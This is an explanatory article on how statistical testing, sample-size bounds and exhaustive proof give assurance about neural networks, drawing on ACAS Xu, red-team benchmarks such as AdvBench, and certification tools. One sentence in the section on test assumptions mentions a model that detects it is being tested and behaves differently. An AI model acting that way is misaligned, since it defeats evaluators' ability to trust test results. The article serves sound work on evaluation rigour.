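# Statistical testing and exhaustive proof as assurance for neural networks and other learned components

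## What do a passed test, a statistical bound and a proof each say?

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Most are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. A network can do well on every example and still go wrong on an input that nobody tried. Engineers have two main ways to limit that risk. One is statistical testing, in which they run the network on random inputs and infer from the results how often it fails. The other is exhaustive proof, which shows mathematically that the network meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated set.

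The word "verification" can refer to either formal or statistical techniques. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) uses it for both, and keeps "testing" for trials on purpose-built sets of disturbed images.

### An aircraft example

Much of the research uses ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the first version was a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concern about the memory of certified avionics hardware. Engineers then tried replacing it with 45 small neural networks, which together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: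 "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is the best action.

A property is a precise statement of what the output must satisfy for given inputs. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) writes it as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. The precondition of one ACAS Xu property is that the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the intruder's speed is below a numerical limit, and the aircraft's own speed is above another. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" scores below 1,500. An input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition is a counterexample to the property. Such properties cover only fragments of good behaviour. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat correctly, which is why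 people train networks for such tasks.

To ask how often a network fails, one also needs an input distribution D, the probabilities with which inputs are assumed to occur. The failure rate is then

p = P(x violates the property), with x drawn from D.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, write the same quantity as an integral that gives the total probability of violating inputs under D. A failure rate therefore depends on the network, the property and the distribution. The ACAS Xu failure rates below assume a uniform distribution over the inputs that meet the precondition, but real encounters between aircraft may not follow it.

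### The three claims

| Claim | Precise meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No failure in n tests | The inputs x₁, …, xₙ all satisfy the property | Every other input |
| Failure rate below θ with confidence 1 − δ | If p is θ or more, the procedure issues this certificate with probability at most δ | Where the remaining failures lie; other distributions; whether this certificate is one of the wrong ones |
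| The property holds for every input in the set X | No x in X violates the property | Inputs outside X |

A passed test shows that the component behaved correctly on the n inputs tested. Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification work ran the collision-avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they consider insufficient to show that a network with continuous inputs has no faulty behaviour. Webb and colleagues measured how much a far larger test can miss. They tested 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of these properties, 172 were known to have violations, but ten billion random inputs per property found no violation for 8 of the 172.

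How the tester picks the inputs matters as much as their number. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) object that ordinary test suites and specialised attacks do not quantify how sure anyone can be afterwards that the property holds. Independent random draws from D make this possible, and enough of them turn a passed test into a statistical bound.

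The statistical bound has two parameters. The tolerance θ is the largest acceptable failure rate, and δ is an upper limit on the probability that the procedure certifies a network it should have rejected. Baluta and colleagues add a small margin η. Their procedure must answer "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ when the failure rate is at most θ, and "no" with probability at least 1 − δ when it exceeds θ + η. Between θ and θ + η, either answer is allowed. Even a correct bound permits failures, and it does not show where they are. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop of researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, lists two further weaknesses of probabilistic guarantees: they can miss rare events, and they rest on assumptions about the input distribution that may not hold in practice.

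The third claim doesn't depend on how inputs are distributed. It covers only inputs in the set X, and it applies to the running program only insofar as the mathematics matches what the program computes. Reluplex, the proof tool that Katz and colleagues built, uses rounded numbers for speed. They say their safeguards against rounding error increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee them.

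When the third claim is false, a yes-or-no answer also gives rather little information. A second ACAS Xu property, φ2, requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst of the five scores when the intruder is distant and much slower. On one of the networks, a standard proof tool returns a single violating input and stops. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) presents a counting method that found that at least 2.35% of the inputs covered by the property violate it.

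*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) gives figures for another network and the same φ2. The exact failure rate is 0.15%, so the universal claim is false. At that rate, 1,000 random tests would all pass about 22% of the time. A sampling method put the rate below 0.73% with 99.9% confidence. That bound is correct, but it is about five times the exact rate. The paper's own method proved, after an hour of computing, that the rate lies between 0.08% and 0.29%. A proof can therefore bound a failure rate. Such a proof removes the doubt that δ stands for, but it still depends on D.

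### What confidence means

When a sampling procedure certifies a network at 99% confidence, the 99% describes the procedure. If someone ran it many times on a network that misses the tolerance, with fresh random tests each time, at most 1% of the runs would end in a certificate. The theory doesn't give the probability that a particular certificate is right, so 99% confidence doesn't mean that the network has a 99% chance of meeting the tolerance.

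The two readings can differ widely. Suppose a developer submits 1,000 networks, of which 10 meet the tolerance and always pass, while 990 miss it and each have the maximum 1% chance of passing. On average, about ten bad networks pass along with the ten good ones, so about half of all certificates are false. If instead 990 networks are good and 10 are bad, about one certificate in 10,000 is false. The same procedure works as specified in both cases. The share of false certificates also depends on how common good networks are among those submitted, which cannot be determined from one network's test results.

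Statisticians call such a starting assumption a prior distribution. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, designed them to work without one. *Bayesian prediction intervals for assessing P-value variability in prospective replication studies* explains that assigning a probability to the unknown quantity itself requires a prior, so Neyman used the probability of the data instead. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes his reply when the question is whether one particular interval contains the true value with the stated probability: "The answer is obviously in the negative."

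They also give an example that makes the mistake obvious. A procedure takes two independent measurements of a quantity. If the first is larger, it reports that the true mean lies between minus infinity and infinity; otherwise it reports an empty interval. The procedure is right half the time, so it has 50% confidence, yet anyone who sees the result knows whether it is right.

The misreading is common even among specialists. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misunderstandings in every group (*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*). In practice, δ holds only for one planned run on a network being certified. If a developer reruns a 99% procedure on a bad network until it passes, the chance of a false certificate within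 100 attempts is up to 63%.

### Probability zero and impossibility

A failure rate of exactly zero does not prove that a property holds for every input. A network small enough to check by hand shows this. It uses ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network takes one number x between −1 and 1, feeds x to one ReLU and −x to another, and outputs minus the sum of the two results, which is −|x|. The property that the output stays below zero fails only at x = 0.

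A number drawn uniformly from the interval equals 0 with probability zero. The failure rate is therefore zero, and any number of random tests will pass with probability one, even though a violating input exists. Mathematicians say that the violating set has measure zero. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (2015) gives the example of a line segment in a plane, which has no area, so a random point in the plane lands on it with probability zero. Webb and colleagues at first equate a failure rate of zero with a formally verifiable network, but in their discussion they correctly acknowledge that counterexamples may exist on a set of measure zero.

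In practice an isolated bad point like this is unusual. Small changes in a ReLU network's input make only small changes in its output, so if the output exceeds its limit even slightly, it also does so for nearby inputs, and the violating region has some volume, though perhaps an extremely small one. More often, a network that can fail has a failure rate of zero because the test distribution leaves out the inputs where it fails. If the tester samples from recorded flights and no recorded intruder approached from directly behind, the network could fail in every such encounter without increasing p. A failure rate of zero under one distribution therefore proves nothing about X as a whole, although a proof over X does guarantee a failure rate of zero under every distribution confined to X.

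A universal claim is much easier to disprove than to prove, because one violating input is enough. The input can come from a random test, an attack, a proof tool or a guess, since anyone can check it by running the network once. Webb and colleagues therefore describe their sampling method as giving a formal demonstration when it finds a violation and a statistical statement when it finds none. For one ACAS Xu property, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to find a counterexample that confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations. A single failure does not refute a statistical bound in the same way, because a bound allows some failures. The network with a failure rate of 0.15% has many violating inputs but is well within a tolerance of 1%.

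### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove the universal claim. Boetius and colleagues call it sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples genuine, and complete if it also produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. A sound but incomplete verifier may stop without an answer, but its proofs are still valid. Baluta and colleagues note that if a complete verifier fails to confirm a property, some input violates it, but if an incomplete verifier fails, such an input may or may not exist.

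The two-ReLU network shows how an incomplete verifier can fail to decide a true property. Here the property is that the output stays above −1.5 for x between −1 and 1, which is true because −|x| never drops below −1 in that range. Interval arithmetic, a simple incomplete method, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that the output lies between −2 and 0. This range is too wide because the method does not account for the fact that the two ReLUs are never positive together. Since the range extends below −1.5, the method can neither prove nor disprove the property.

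Splitting the input range at zero fixes this. For x between 0 and 1, the second ReLU outputs 0, the output lies between −1 and 0, and the property holds. The other half works the same way. Repeated splitting, known as branch and bound, can turn an incomplete method into a complete one. The number of cases may grow very fast, which is why proofs take a lot of computation, and "finite time" may be too long to be practical. Reluplex proved the 1,500-point property for 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and timed out on the other four.

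### Local robustness

Researchers most often check local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a given distance of one chosen input. Katz and colleagues measure distance by the largest change in any single input number. They tested five points on one ACAS Xu network at five distances from 0.01 to 0.1. At the first point, the advisory could change within a distance of 0.05, but Reluplex proved that it could not change within 0.025. Another point was robust at all five distances. Each result applies only to the neighbourhood of the chosen point. It also does not show that the answer is correct, since a network that gives the same wrong advisory throughout a neighbourhood is locally robust there.

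Robustness can be tested, bounded statistically or proved. Baluta and colleagues use sampling to bound the fraction of nearby inputs that change the answer. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, consider worst-case definitions too strong for practical networks to satisfy. They propose requiring robustness with probability at least 1 − ε over the input distribution.

### Whether the property is the right one

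Every claim above, whether it rests on sampling or proof, is only as good as the property it is about. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who hold that specification is harder than verification. Writing a collision-avoidance property, for example, takes an expert in such systems, and even an expert may leave out a corner case.

A property can also be too strict. Katz and colleagues found that φ2 fails on 35 of the ACAS Xu networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may keep turning for a while even though the intruder is far away. Later studies still used φ2 as a benchmark, and the failure rates of 0.15% and 2.35% quoted above measure departures from a rule that the aircraft did not need to follow.

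## How many random tests does it take to certify a given failure rate?

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from D, runs the network on each and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were exactly θ, each test would pass with probability 1 − θ, and all n would pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. A higher failure rate makes a clean run less likely still. The tester therefore chooses n so that

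(1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ δ.

A network that misses the tolerance then has a clean run with probability at most δ, so a clean run certifies a failure rate below θ with confidence 1 − δ. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − θ)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / θ,

since −ln(1 − θ) is almost equal to θ when θ is small. At 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/θ tests. At 99% it is about 4.6, which makes 4.6/θ.

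Medical researchers know the 95% version as the rule of three. After n operations without a given complication, its true risk may still be as high as 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when many were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

| Tolerance θ | Clean tests needed at 95% | Clean tests needed at 99% |
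|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 461 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests than lowering the failure rate. Cutting δ from 5% to one in a million raises the number of tests from 3/θ to 13.8/θ, less than a fivefold increase. Cutting θ by the same factor of 50,000 multiplies the number of tests by 50,000. Regulators set aviation targets per flight hour, and these are of the same order as the failure rate in the last row.

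The formula also gives the failure rate that a finished test can certify. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that ask a language model for harmful output. If a model gives no harmful answers, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers to the 520 prompts 59.4% of the time.

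These counts protect against certifying a bad network, but a good network can still fail the test. With θ = 0.001 and 2,995 tests, a network that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of passing without a failure. One that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate fails the test about one time in four. To have a 95% chance of passing, a network needs a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000, 58 times lower than the rate the test certifies. A developer whose network is only a little better than the tolerance has to plan for some failures.

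### When some tests fail

With k failures in n tests, the same reasoning applies to a slightly larger event. The tester asks how high the failure rate could be before k or fewer failures became too unlikely, and takes as the upper bound the value of p that solves

P(at most k failures in n tests, given p) = δ.

This is the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson bound. It uses the exact binomial probabilities, so its confidence is at least 1 − δ whatever the true failure rate is. For k = 0 it reduces to the zero-failure bound. For θ = 0.001 at 95% confidence, the counts are as follows.

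| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Approximate multiple of 1/θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7,752 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 10,511 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 16,959 | 17.0 |

The first failure adds about 1,750 tests to the number required, and each later one adds somewhat fewer. As the number of tests grows, the allowed proportion of failures rises towards θ. Ten failures are allowed in 16,959 tests, which is 0.06%, compared with a tolerance of 0.1%.

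Software often reports the two-sided interval instead, which assigns half of δ to a lower limit. After n tests with no failures, a two-sided 95% interval ends at about 3.7/n, so the one-sided version is better for a tester who only needs an upper limit. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution is a worse choice. Its width is proportional to √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of failures, so if no test fails, the width is zero and the interval puts the failure rate at exactly zero, even after only ten tests.

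### Estimating a rate costs far more than bounding it

Sometimes the tester wants to know what the failure rate is, to within some error ε, and has no idea beforehand whether it is high or low. Hoeffding's inequality covers this case. For n independent tests,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, n is about 1.84 million tests, roughly 600 times the 2,995 tests needed to show that the failure rate is below 0.001 when no test fails.

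Most of the difference arises because the number of failures varies less when failures are rare, since nearly all the outcomes are the same. The typical sampling error of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/n), and p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half the tests fail but only about 0.001 when one in a thousand does. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every p, including one half, so it requires enough tests for the largest variation. Near p = 0.001, about 4,000 tests would already give an error of about 0.001. This accounts for a factor of about 250. Another factor of two arises because the inequality is loose even at one half. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) report in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that an error of 0.01 requires 18,445 tests by Hoeffding's inequality and at most 9,701 by Clopper–Pearson. They advise against using Hoeffding's inequality for probabilities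 at all.

The gap widens as failures get rarer, because the number of tests grows with 1/ε² for the Hoeffding estimate but only with 1/θ for the clean run. When ε and θ are both one in a million, the Hoeffding estimate takes 1.8 trillion tests and the clean run takes three million.

Chernoff bounds lie between these two. They take the size of the rate into account, and Baluta and colleagues build their method on them. One of the two they state is

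P(p̂ ≤ p − η) ≤ exp(−nη²/(2p)).

When p and η both equal θ, the left-hand side is the chance of a run with no failures at a failure rate of θ, and the bound becomes exp(−nθ/2). This gives a count of 6/θ, which is double the exact answer but scales correctly with θ. Chernoff bounds lose this advantage if the tester applies them without knowing that p is small. For such a case, with a threshold of 0.1, a margin of 0.001 and 99% confidence, Baluta and colleagues calculate that more than 55 million tests are needed. Hoeffding's inequality gives about 10.6 million for the same guarantee. Their tool PROVERO avoids most of these tests by checking a series of easier thresholds.

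Computer scientists call an estimate "probably approximately correct", or PAC, if it lies within an error margin ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability. As with confidence, the probability 1 − δ describes the procedure.

### Why the size of the network does not matter

None of these formulas depends on the number of inputs or adjustable parameters. Each test has the same probability p of failure, so the number of failures in n tests follows the same binomial distribution for any network with that p. Estimation by random draws is called Monte Carlo, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in any number of dimensions.

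The number of random tests needed to certify a given failure rate does not depend on how many inputs a network has. An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers, while an image network for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, takes 150,528. Both need 2,995 random tests without a failure to show a failure rate below 0.001 at 95% confidence. Testing every combination of ten values per input would take 100,000 runs for the ACAS Xu network and 10¹⁵⁰˒⁵²⁸ for the image network, and would still leave each network's behaviour between the chosen values untested.

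This is why sampling, which only requires running the network, can still be used when proof is unavailable. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) notes that properties of small networks can be formally verified, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large.

Each test takes longer on a larger network. Baluta and colleagues cite 70.9 milliseconds per image for an optimised network of 152 layers. At that speed on one processor, 2,995 tests take three and a half minutes, three million take about two and a half days, and three billion take 6.7 years. The 55 million tests in their example would take more than 1,083 hours. The tests are independent, so adding processors shortens the wait in proportion, though the total amount of computing stays the same. If each test needs a simulated drive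 or a human reader to judge the answer, it may take thousands of times longer.

Dimension also affects how hard it is to draw the inputs. Drawing five numbers from a uniform distribution is trivial, but uniformly random pixels look like static, and nobody knows a formula for the distribution of real street scenes. Testers use recordings or a simulator instead, and the bound then applies to the distribution they represent.

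### Statistical model checking and tests that stop early

Sampling was used to verify other systems before it was used on neural networks. Model checking is a family of methods that decide whether a system meets a formal requirement by working through its possible states, and a realistic system can have an enormous number of them. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) proposed simulating the system instead. Its requirements have the form "with probability at least 0.99, the system reaches a goal state within ten seconds". The program generates random runs, checks each one against the requirement and applies a statistical test to the results. This became known as statistical model checking. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) notes that the running time doesn't depend on the size of the state space, which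 is the same independence from dimension described above. It also notes that the system must be purely random. If some choices have no probabilities attached, such as the moves of an opponent, there is no single distribution to sample from.

Younes and Simmons did not fix the number of runs in advance. They used the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald had published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). For failure rates it works like this. The tester names a rate p₁ that is unacceptable and a lower rate p₀ that is clearly good enough. Between them lies an indifference region, where either verdict will do. After n tests with k failures, the tester computes how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀ does:

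L = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Each failure raises L, and each pass lowers it slightly. If α is the accepted chance of rejecting a good network, the tester certifies as soon as L ≤ δ/(1 − α), rejects as soon as L ≥ (1 − δ)/α, and otherwise runs another test. These limits are close approximations. The two conditions are reversed in the 2002 paper, and Legay and Delahaye repeat the error.

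With p₁ = 0.001, p₀ = 0.0001 and a 5% limit on each kind of error, each failure multiplies L by ten. A network with no failures is certified after 3,270 tests, and each failure adds about 2,560 tests to that number. Two failures within the first 1,846 tests lead to rejection. A network that fails 1% of the time is usually rejected after about 200 tests. A network at the good rate p₀ needs roughly 4,000 tests on average, while the best plan with a fixed number of tests and the same error limits takes 6,294 and allows two failures.

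That saving is typical. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Sequential analysis* reports a saving of nearly half the observations for a standard case with error probabilities of 3% or less. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer observations on average when the true rate is p₀ or p₁. The proof does not cover rates between the two, and Younes and Simmons found in simulations that the average number of runs peaks when the true failure rate is close to the tolerated one.

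### What the guarantee assumes

All the counts so far assume that the tests are independent, the component stays the same, the test inputs come from the right distribution, there is a reliable way to tell whether a test failed, and the tester fixed the stopping rule in advance. If one of these assumptions is false, nothing in the calculation will show it.

Tests that resemble each other are not independent. Ten thousand consecutive video frames from one drive may amount to a few dozen separate situations. Kaur describes the usual correction for prompts written from shared templates. If prompts come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, then n prompts carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 2,995 prompts without a failure provide about as much evidence as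 880 independent ones. Kaur calls this a first-order approximation, and testers still need a value for the correlation. Testers can also easily count the wrong unit. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported four bad cases among 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five answers per prompt. The share of bad answers, which is what users would experience, can't be worked out from those numbers.

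The component must be the same in every test and in later use. It may behave randomly, as Baluta and colleagues allow, as long as no run depends on earlier runs. An assistant that uses information from previous conversations breaks this condition. A developer also breaks it by finding a failure, retraining the network until it handles that input, and repeating the same 2,995 tests. The retrained network may pass them all, but it has been fitted to those tests, so a valid certificate needs newly drawn ones. A model that detects a test and behaves differently during it is in effect a different component from the one in use.

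If the test inputs come from the wrong distribution, the bound can be worthless, as in the earlier example of recorded flights in which no intruder approached from behind. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use, and real attacks might look much more like them.

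### When the judge makes mistakes

For an aircraft network, a comparison of two numbers decides whether a test failed. For written answers the judge is often another language model, and it makes errors. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to allow for this. Let TPR be the share of real failures that the judge flags and FPR the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. A true failure rate of θ then appears as a flagged rate of

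θ′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·θ,

and the tester must show that the flagged rate is below θ′. If a judge raises no false alarms but misses half the failures, θ′ is θ/2 and the clean run has to be twice as long. A tester who doesn't know about the missed failures will claim 0.001 on evidence that supports only 0.002.

False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs, and the tolerance is 0.001. Then θ′ is 1.089%, while a perfect network would be flagged 1% of the time, so the test has to distinguish rates only 0.089 percentage points apart. Even if the judge's error rates were known exactly, a perfect network would need about 37,000 tests for an even chance of passing. But the tester has to estimate the false-alarm rate from outputs that people have checked, and with 3,000 of those the estimate has a typical error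 of 0.18 percentage points, about twice that difference. The same 3,000 human checks would have been enough to certify the network directly if they had found no failures.

The method is therefore better suited to larger tolerances. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 labels from the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same relation to correct a measured score. In their example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. By their formula, a system that is right 99% of the time would score 89.4% with this judge, so its measured failure rate would be 10.6% instead of 1%. The correction removes this bias, but in one of their cases it takes about 200 human-checked examples to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points.

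### When the tester keeps looking

Extending a test after seeing a failure raises the risk of wrongly certifying a network. Suppose a tester plans to certify after 2,995 clean tests for θ = 0.001, but one failure turns up. The table above shows that 4,742 tests with one failure are also enough, so the tester carries on to 4,742 and certifies if no more failures appear. Each plan on its own has a 5% risk of certifying a network whose failure rate is exactly θ. Using the second plan as a fallback raises the risk to 7.6%, because such a network gets two chances to pass. A further extension to 6,294 tests with two failures raises it to 9.4%.

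Budde and colleagues found this mistake in widely used software. Of ten statistical model checkers that let the user set the precision, only two estimated probabilities with a provably valid method by default. Most of the others recomputed a confidence interval after every run and stopped once it was narrow enough. This is invalid even with Clopper–Pearson intervals, because the interval's width depends on the same results as the estimate.

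Wald's test avoids the problem because its limits allow for a check after every test. A newer family of methods lets the tester stop at any moment, for any reason. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, apply one to a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next run shows a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. For a plain failure rate, the method can be pictured as a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the rate is θ or more. Each pass multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λθ and each failure by 1 + λ(θ − 1), where λ is the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every test and certify with 95% confidence that the rate is below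 θ once the gambler has 20 dollars.

For θ = 0.001 and λ = 1, a run with no failures achieves certification after 2,998 tests, only three more than the fixed plan, but a single failure loses 99.9% of the money. With λ = 0.5, a run with no failures takes 5,993 tests, and each failure adds only about 1,385 more. Li and colleagues average over all bet sizes between 0 and 1, so the tester doesn't have to guess beforehand how many failures there will be.

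## Which sampling tools certify neural networks, and what have they shown?

A tester who expects no failures needs no special software. If about 4.6/θ random tests all pass, the tester can be 99% confident that the failure rate is at most θ, the tolerated rate. Researchers have built tools for harder cases, such as networks that fail at close to the tolerated rate, inputs with no upper limit, and networks whose weights (adjustable numbers) are random.

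### PROVERO

Baluta and colleagues' tool, PROVERO, needs far fewer tests than plain estimation when the failure rate is well above or below the tolerance. In their example, with a tolerance of θ = 0.1 and an error margin of η = 0.001, estimation takes over 55 million tests, or 1,083 hours. If the true failure rate is 0.3, PROVERO rejects the network after 4,246 tests, which take about five minutes. It needs so few because a coarse estimate is enough to distinguish 0.3 from 0.1.

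The basic step tests two hypotheses on one set of samples. Given two rates θ₁ < θ₂, PROVERO draws

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

inputs and compares the share of failures with a cut-off between the two rates. If p is at most θ₁, the share exceeds the cut-off with probability at most δ. If p is above θ₂, the share falls below the cut-off with probability at most δ. For values of p in between, the result carries no guarantee. The number of tests depends mainly on the gap between the two rates. With δ = 0.01, it takes 875 inputs to tell 0.15 from 0.25, but 4.6 million to tell 0.1 from 0.101.

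PROVERO therefore starts with wide gaps. In the example, it first tests 0 against 0.1 and ends the run with "yes" if the result favours the lower rate. Otherwise, it tests 0.101 against 1 and ends the run with "no" if the result favours the higher rate. If neither test ends the run, PROVERO halves both intervals by moving their outer ends towards the tolerance, so the next intervals are 0.05 to 0.1 and 0.101 to about 0.55. It tests 0.1 against 0.101 only when the intervals have shrunk to the width η. Because any test could give a wrong result, PROVERO divides δ by the largest possible number of tests, about 19 here.

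The opening test can return "yes" only if no sample fails, because the cut-off is 0 when θ₁ is 0. The formula then gives twice the exact number of samples needed, as Chernoff bounds do for any test that allows no failures.

PROVERO may answer either "yes" or "no" when the failure rate is between θ and θ + η, so a "yes" certifies only that the rate is at most θ + η, with confidence 1 − δ. In some of the experiments, the margin η (0.001) is larger than the tolerance θ (0.0001), so a "yes" certifies a failure rate of at most 0.0011, eleven times the tolerance.

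### PROVERO compared with a verifier

The experiments concern local robustness. Baluta and colleagues define "adversarial density" as the share of inputs within a given distance of a chosen input for which the network gives a different answer. PROVERO tests whether this share is small, while ERAN, an incomplete verifier that passes ranges of values through the network, tries to prove that it is zero.

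The first comparison used 33 networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. When every pixel could change by more than 0.05, ERAN returned no answer for more than half of the images. PROVERO finished within ten minutes in all of these cases and returned "yes" or "no" in over 95% of them. With θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, it needed an average of about 80,000 tests per image. Wherever ERAN found a proof, PROVERO also returned "yes".

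Baluta and colleagues also tested both tools on five networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These have 15 to 50 million hidden units each, compared with at most about 90,000 in the digit networks. ERAN timed out on all five, while PROVERO finished within 2,000 seconds per image and left fewer than 2% of cases undecided.

These results show that sampling can handle networks that a leading verifier of the time could not. They don't replace the missing proofs, because a small adversarial density is a weaker claim than a density of zero. PROVERO also used more tests than the task requires. With θ and η both set to 0.001, it averaged about 650,000 tests per image on three of the ImageNet networks. A plan with a fixed number of tests needs roughly 33,000 to distinguish a density of 0.001 from one of 0.002, with a 1% chance of error on each side.

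### A single test in place of the intervals

*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the series of intervals with one sequential test. The tool keeps an upper and a lower confidence limit on the failure rate and corrects both for repeated checks. It accepts when the upper limit falls to θ, rejects when the lower limit rises above θ + η, and returns no verdict if it reaches a preset number of tests first. Acceptance therefore certifies a failure rate of at most θ. On four combinations of network and data, PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples as ProCerDCL for a weaker guarantee.

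The tool's main purpose is to check compilers, programs that rewrite a trained network so that it runs faster on particular hardware. The rewriting changes how numbers are rounded and occasionally changes an answer. The tool samples random inputs near a chosen one and counts a failure when the original and compiled networks give different labels. With θ = 0.001, ProCerDCL accepted 817 of 840 cases, rejected 4 and was inconclusive on 19. An acceptance shows that the two versions rarely disagree near that input, but both may give the same wrong label.

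Li, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the compiled network always behaves the same way. It usually did, but one digit-recognition network changed 4 of 25,088 answers when it processed images one at a time instead of in batches of 256. The certificate therefore holds only for the batch size used in the test.

### DeepPAC

PROVERO and ProCerDCL record only whether each test passed, not how close the network came to failing. DeepPAC, a tool presented in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022), uses that information. For a network with two possible answers, let d(x) be the score of the wrong answer minus the score of the right one, which is negative when the network is right. DeepPAC samples inputs from a region around the chosen one and fits a function g(x), a constant plus a multiple of each input number. It picks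 the g that minimises λ, the largest gap between g(x) and d(x) over the sample. It then finds the highest value of g in the whole region, which is easy for such a function, and issues a certificate if that value plus λ is negative.

The gap λ comes from a finite sample, so it may be too small for other inputs. Scenario optimisation, a technique from control engineering, limits how often. If the program adjusts m quantities to fit K random samples, and

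K ≥ (2/θ) · (ln(1/δ) + m),

then with confidence 1 − δ the fitted gap is too small for at most a share θ of all inputs. The term m is there because a function with more adjustable quantities can match a sample more closely by luck.

In a worked example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, DeepPAC adjusts three coefficients and λ, which takes 2,182 samples for θ = 0.01 and 99.9% confidence. It obtains g(x) = −22.4 + 2.80x₁ − 9.10x₂, with λ = 9.82. The highest value of g is −10.51, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Adding λ gives −0.69, which is below zero, so DeepPAC certifies the network.

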